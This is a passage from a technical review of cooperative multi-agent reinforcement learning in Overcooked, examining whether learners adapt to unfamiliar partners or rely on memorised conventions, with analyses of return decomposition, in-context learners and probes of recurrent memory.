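When the self-play policies played with copies of themselves, about 80% of the subtasks they completed were fetching onions or loading them into the pot. They almost never served a soup, although they could earn points for the earlier steps. A learner trained with such partners gains little by loading onions itself, and the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play learners never loaded any with any of the four held-out partners. When a partner also tried to serve, nobody filled the pot. With the partner that loaded onions without starting the pot, the self-play learner fetched a dish 22 times per episode and never started the pot.

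The learner does well with the held-out partner that lets it keep its usual role but fails when it has to take a different one, as one would expect if it were relying on a stored response.

PopPlay changed roles depending on its partner, loading about five onions per episode with the partners that served and almost none with those that loaded. However, it may have learned both roles from its training partners. Teiletche and colleagues say a larger population helps because it is more likely to include a partner resembling the new one, and relying on that resemblance is memorisation by the definition used here.

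Their experiment with population size fits this explanation. Every learner trained with one or two distinct partners scored about zero with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the average return with the most difficult held-out partner rose to as much as 39. PopPlay also trained with the same kind of partner as the held-out ones, programs built around a style of play, while the other learners trained with neural networks and were then tested with programs.

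PopPlay's lead over CoMeDi depends on a single partner, the cook that loads onions and starts the pot. Without that partner, CoMeDi would average 88 and PopPlay 47.

### When returns rise with unfamiliar partners

A learner can also do better with partners it hasn't trained with than with its own teammate. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) compared two rules for updating an agent's network from its experience. They used MAPPO, a standard method designed by people, and Disco103, which earlier researchers had discovered automatically by training agents in single-player games.

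Researchers trained 12 pairs of cooks with each method in Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen, then tested one cook from each pair with ten held-out partners. Four of these partners had learned by reinforcement learning and four by imitation, while two followed scripts that covered the whole recipe. MAPPO cooks averaged 18.5 points with their original teammates but only 3.0 with the held-out partners. Disco103 cooks averaged 2.8 with their original teammates and 10.0 with the held-out partners.

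Luo and Li conclude that MAPPO had learned rigid conventions while Disco103 had stayed flexible. They also tested each cook's network before training, which makes another explanation possible. The table combines their averages. The figures for the eight unscripted partners follow from the other results.

| Partners | MAPPO: untrained | MAPPO: trained | Disco103: untrained | Disco103: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
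| **All ten held-out partners** | 12.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| **Two scripted partners** | 63.5 | 11.5 | 64.0 | 47.2 |
| **Other eight partners** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With an untrained teammate, the scripted cooks still delivered about three soups per episode, and they account for nearly all of Disco103's 10.0 points. Its score rose because two of the new partners were much more competent than its original teammate, not because it had learned to cooperate with them. Training lowered its return with them by 17 points.

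The fall in MAPPO's score is better evidence of dependence on a teammate. One partner could deliver three soups with an untrained teammate, but the total fell to about half a soup with the trained MAPPO cook. With the other eight partners, both methods scored less than a point, and MAPPO did slightly better. Those partners may have been too weak for any teammate to score much with them, but again there are no best responses to check this.

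### Collisions and a short training budget

Luo and Li also counted the time steps in which the two cooks blocked each other or tried to make conflicting moves. With the held-out partners, this happened in 28.1% of steps for MAPPO and 12.8% for Disco103. Both rates were about 10% before training. An agent that habitually takes the route that worked with its original teammate could collide in this way with any partner who expects to use the same space.

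But collisions probably do not explain the whole loss. MAPPO's collision rate rose by 29 percentage points with the partners trained by imitation, which earned almost nothing in any case. The rate rose by only 8 percentage points with the scripted partners, where MAPPO lost 52 points of return. Disco103's collision rate with the scripted partners barely changed, yet its return also fell. A cook can hinder its partner without colliding, for instance by filling the pot with the wrong thing or taking a dish its partner needs.

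Each training run was also very short, at 262,160 time steps (about 655 episodes), compared with 10 million steps for each best response in JaxAHT. By the end, Disco103 teams delivered a soup in only 9% of episodes and MAPPO teams in 47%. The Disco103 cook may have kept out of its partners' way mainly because it had not yet learned to do much.

Longer training can change such a comparison. In a navigation game, Luo and Li measured how much each learner's return with held-out partners had improved since the start of training. Disco103's improvement was 0.98 points smaller than MAPPO's after 131,080 steps, but 0.13 points larger after eight times as many. They have not reported a similarly long run in Overcooked.

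### Separating a learner's progress from its teammate's

Even a rising score with the original teammate does not show that the learner has improved, because the teammate is learning too. Luo and Li separate the two by saving both agents before and after training. Let F₀ and F₁ be the learner before and after, and P₀ and P₁ its teammate. The team's total progress, J(F₁, P₁) − J(F₀, P₀), is then the sum of three parts:

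- the learner's own gain, J(F₁, P₀) − J(F₀, P₀);
- the teammate's own gain, J(F₀, P₁) − J(F₀, P₀);
- the joint gain, J(F₁, P₁) + J(F₀, P₀) − J(F₁, P₀) − J(F₀, P₁).

In one set of short navigation runs, Disco103 teams improved by 1.07 points. But the trained learner scored 0.12 points lower than its untrained version when each was paired with the untrained teammate. Its score with held-out partners did not clearly change. Someone who looked only at the team's score would have thought the learner was making good progress.

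The joint gain compares matched with swapped pairings, as in the Lunar Lander calculation, but it is harder to interpret here. Suppose a soup requires two competent cooks. The fully trained pair then scores 20 and the other three pairings score 0, so all 20 points count as joint gain, even if each trained cook could work with any competent stranger. Held-out partners are therefore still necessary.

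In a game where two robots fly in formation and one can shield the other from the wind, teams trained with MAPPO and Disco103 improved by almost the same amount, 1.46 and 1.45 points respectively. With held-out partners, the MAPPO learner had improved by only 0.25 points and the Disco103 learner by 0.80. Because the two teams' gains were nearly equal, this is better evidence for Disco103 than its Overcooked result.

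### In-context learners and unseen teammates

In their Overcooked-v2 benchmark, Jing and colleagues found little sign that reading a record of earlier episodes, as CooT does, gives learners the expected advantage with unfamiliar partners. Besides the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, they tested Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer on records of agents gradually learning to play with a partner. The transformer is meant to continue the pattern and improve in the same way with a new partner.

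With the rule-based partners, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points, and a third learner, trained to maximise its return instead of imitating actions, averaged 8.3. Neither did much better than the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which had only matched an agent acting at random. Most of the points came from partners that can cook alone, like the scripted cooks in Cramped Room. On average, each learner gained only a little between its first 20 episodes and its last 20. Tripling the transformers' layers helped a little, but their returns still did not rise as they played.

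On a layout with long distances between ingredients and pots, the transformers scored worse than the random agent. Algorithm Distillation averaged −7.9 and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer −15.9, while the random agent scored 0. Each wrong delivery lost 20 points, so the transformers had presumably learned to deliver soup without learning to check which soup the team needed.

The benchmark tests its learners only with held-out partners, so it does not measure how much worse they do with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones. The transformers learned from the records of agents that finished at about 40 points. If the transformers could match that score with the same partners, their low scores with held-out partners would point to memorisation; otherwise, they might have failed to learn the task at all.

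### What a learner's memory contains

Returns show whether a learner copes with a new partner, but not how. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked inside their learner, a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers forward from one time step to the next as its memory. Training rewarded the network for cooking and did not specifically encourage it to represent its partner.

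Partners in their version of Overcooked could prepare ingredients or serve soup, and they differed in how fast they did each job. After each action, a partner had to wait a fixed number of steps that depended on the job. The learner could not see these waiting times, but it had an extra action that told the partner which job to do. Giving each partner the job it did faster would raise the team's return.

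The researchers then tested whether the memory contained the partner's speeds, using linear probes, which are classifiers that predict from a weighted sum of the numbers in the memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the learner watched its partner work. The learner also tended to give partners the job they were faster at, so its behaviour matched the information in its memory.

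A learner trained with a single partner delivered fewer soups with new partners and was worse at assigning jobs. The probes could still recover some information about new partners' speeds from its memory. A recurrent network's memory can retain traces of whatever it observes, such as how quickly a pot fills, even if training never taught the network to use them. Finding information about a partner in a learner's memory is therefore not enough to show that the learner adapts to that partner.

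The probes were least accurate for a learner that had trained with varied partners but could not choose its partners' jobs. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models develop when a learner can act on them. Part of the difference may instead arise because these partners changed jobs halfway through each test episode, so the learner could not see how fast they were at the second job during the first half. But the researchers also found that a learner that itself worked too fast settled on one policy for every partner, which supports their view that a network learns to track its partner only when doing so is useful.

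In another experiment, they trained the learner with partners that sometimes changed partway through an episode. They then tested the learner with a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients, and after 300 steps replaced that partner with one that was fast at serving. Soup production fell, then recovered as the learner left serving to the new partner. The contents of the learner's memory also became more like those seen in episodes played entirely with the second kind of partner.

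The learner could adapt even when it could not see its partner. In this version, the partner only prepared ingredients and made random moves with a fixed probability between 0 and 100%. The learner saw its own square and what it was holding. After training with varied partners, it delivered an average of 9.4 soups, compared with 5.8 for a learner trained with one partner and 1.1 for a network without memory. Presumably the learner could judge its partner from the state of the pots it used.

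These results show a learner adjusting to individual partners, but it may be able to do so using responses it learned in training. In the main experiment, the training partners waited 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions, and the test partners waited 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10. Some combinations of waits could have occurred in both sets, and the rest were close to familiar ones. A response learned for a training partner that was fast at serving would probably also suit a new partner with the same strength. The researchers trained each kind of learner five times per layout and kept only the best, so the results do not show how reliably training produces this behaviour.

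They suggest moving memories between episodes as a further test. A learner that starts with its memory of an earlier episode with the same partner should adapt faster. Giving it the memory of a partner with the opposite strengths would be more revealing. If the learner relies on the memory, it should first assign the new partner the job that partner does more slowly, and correct itself only after watching the partner work.
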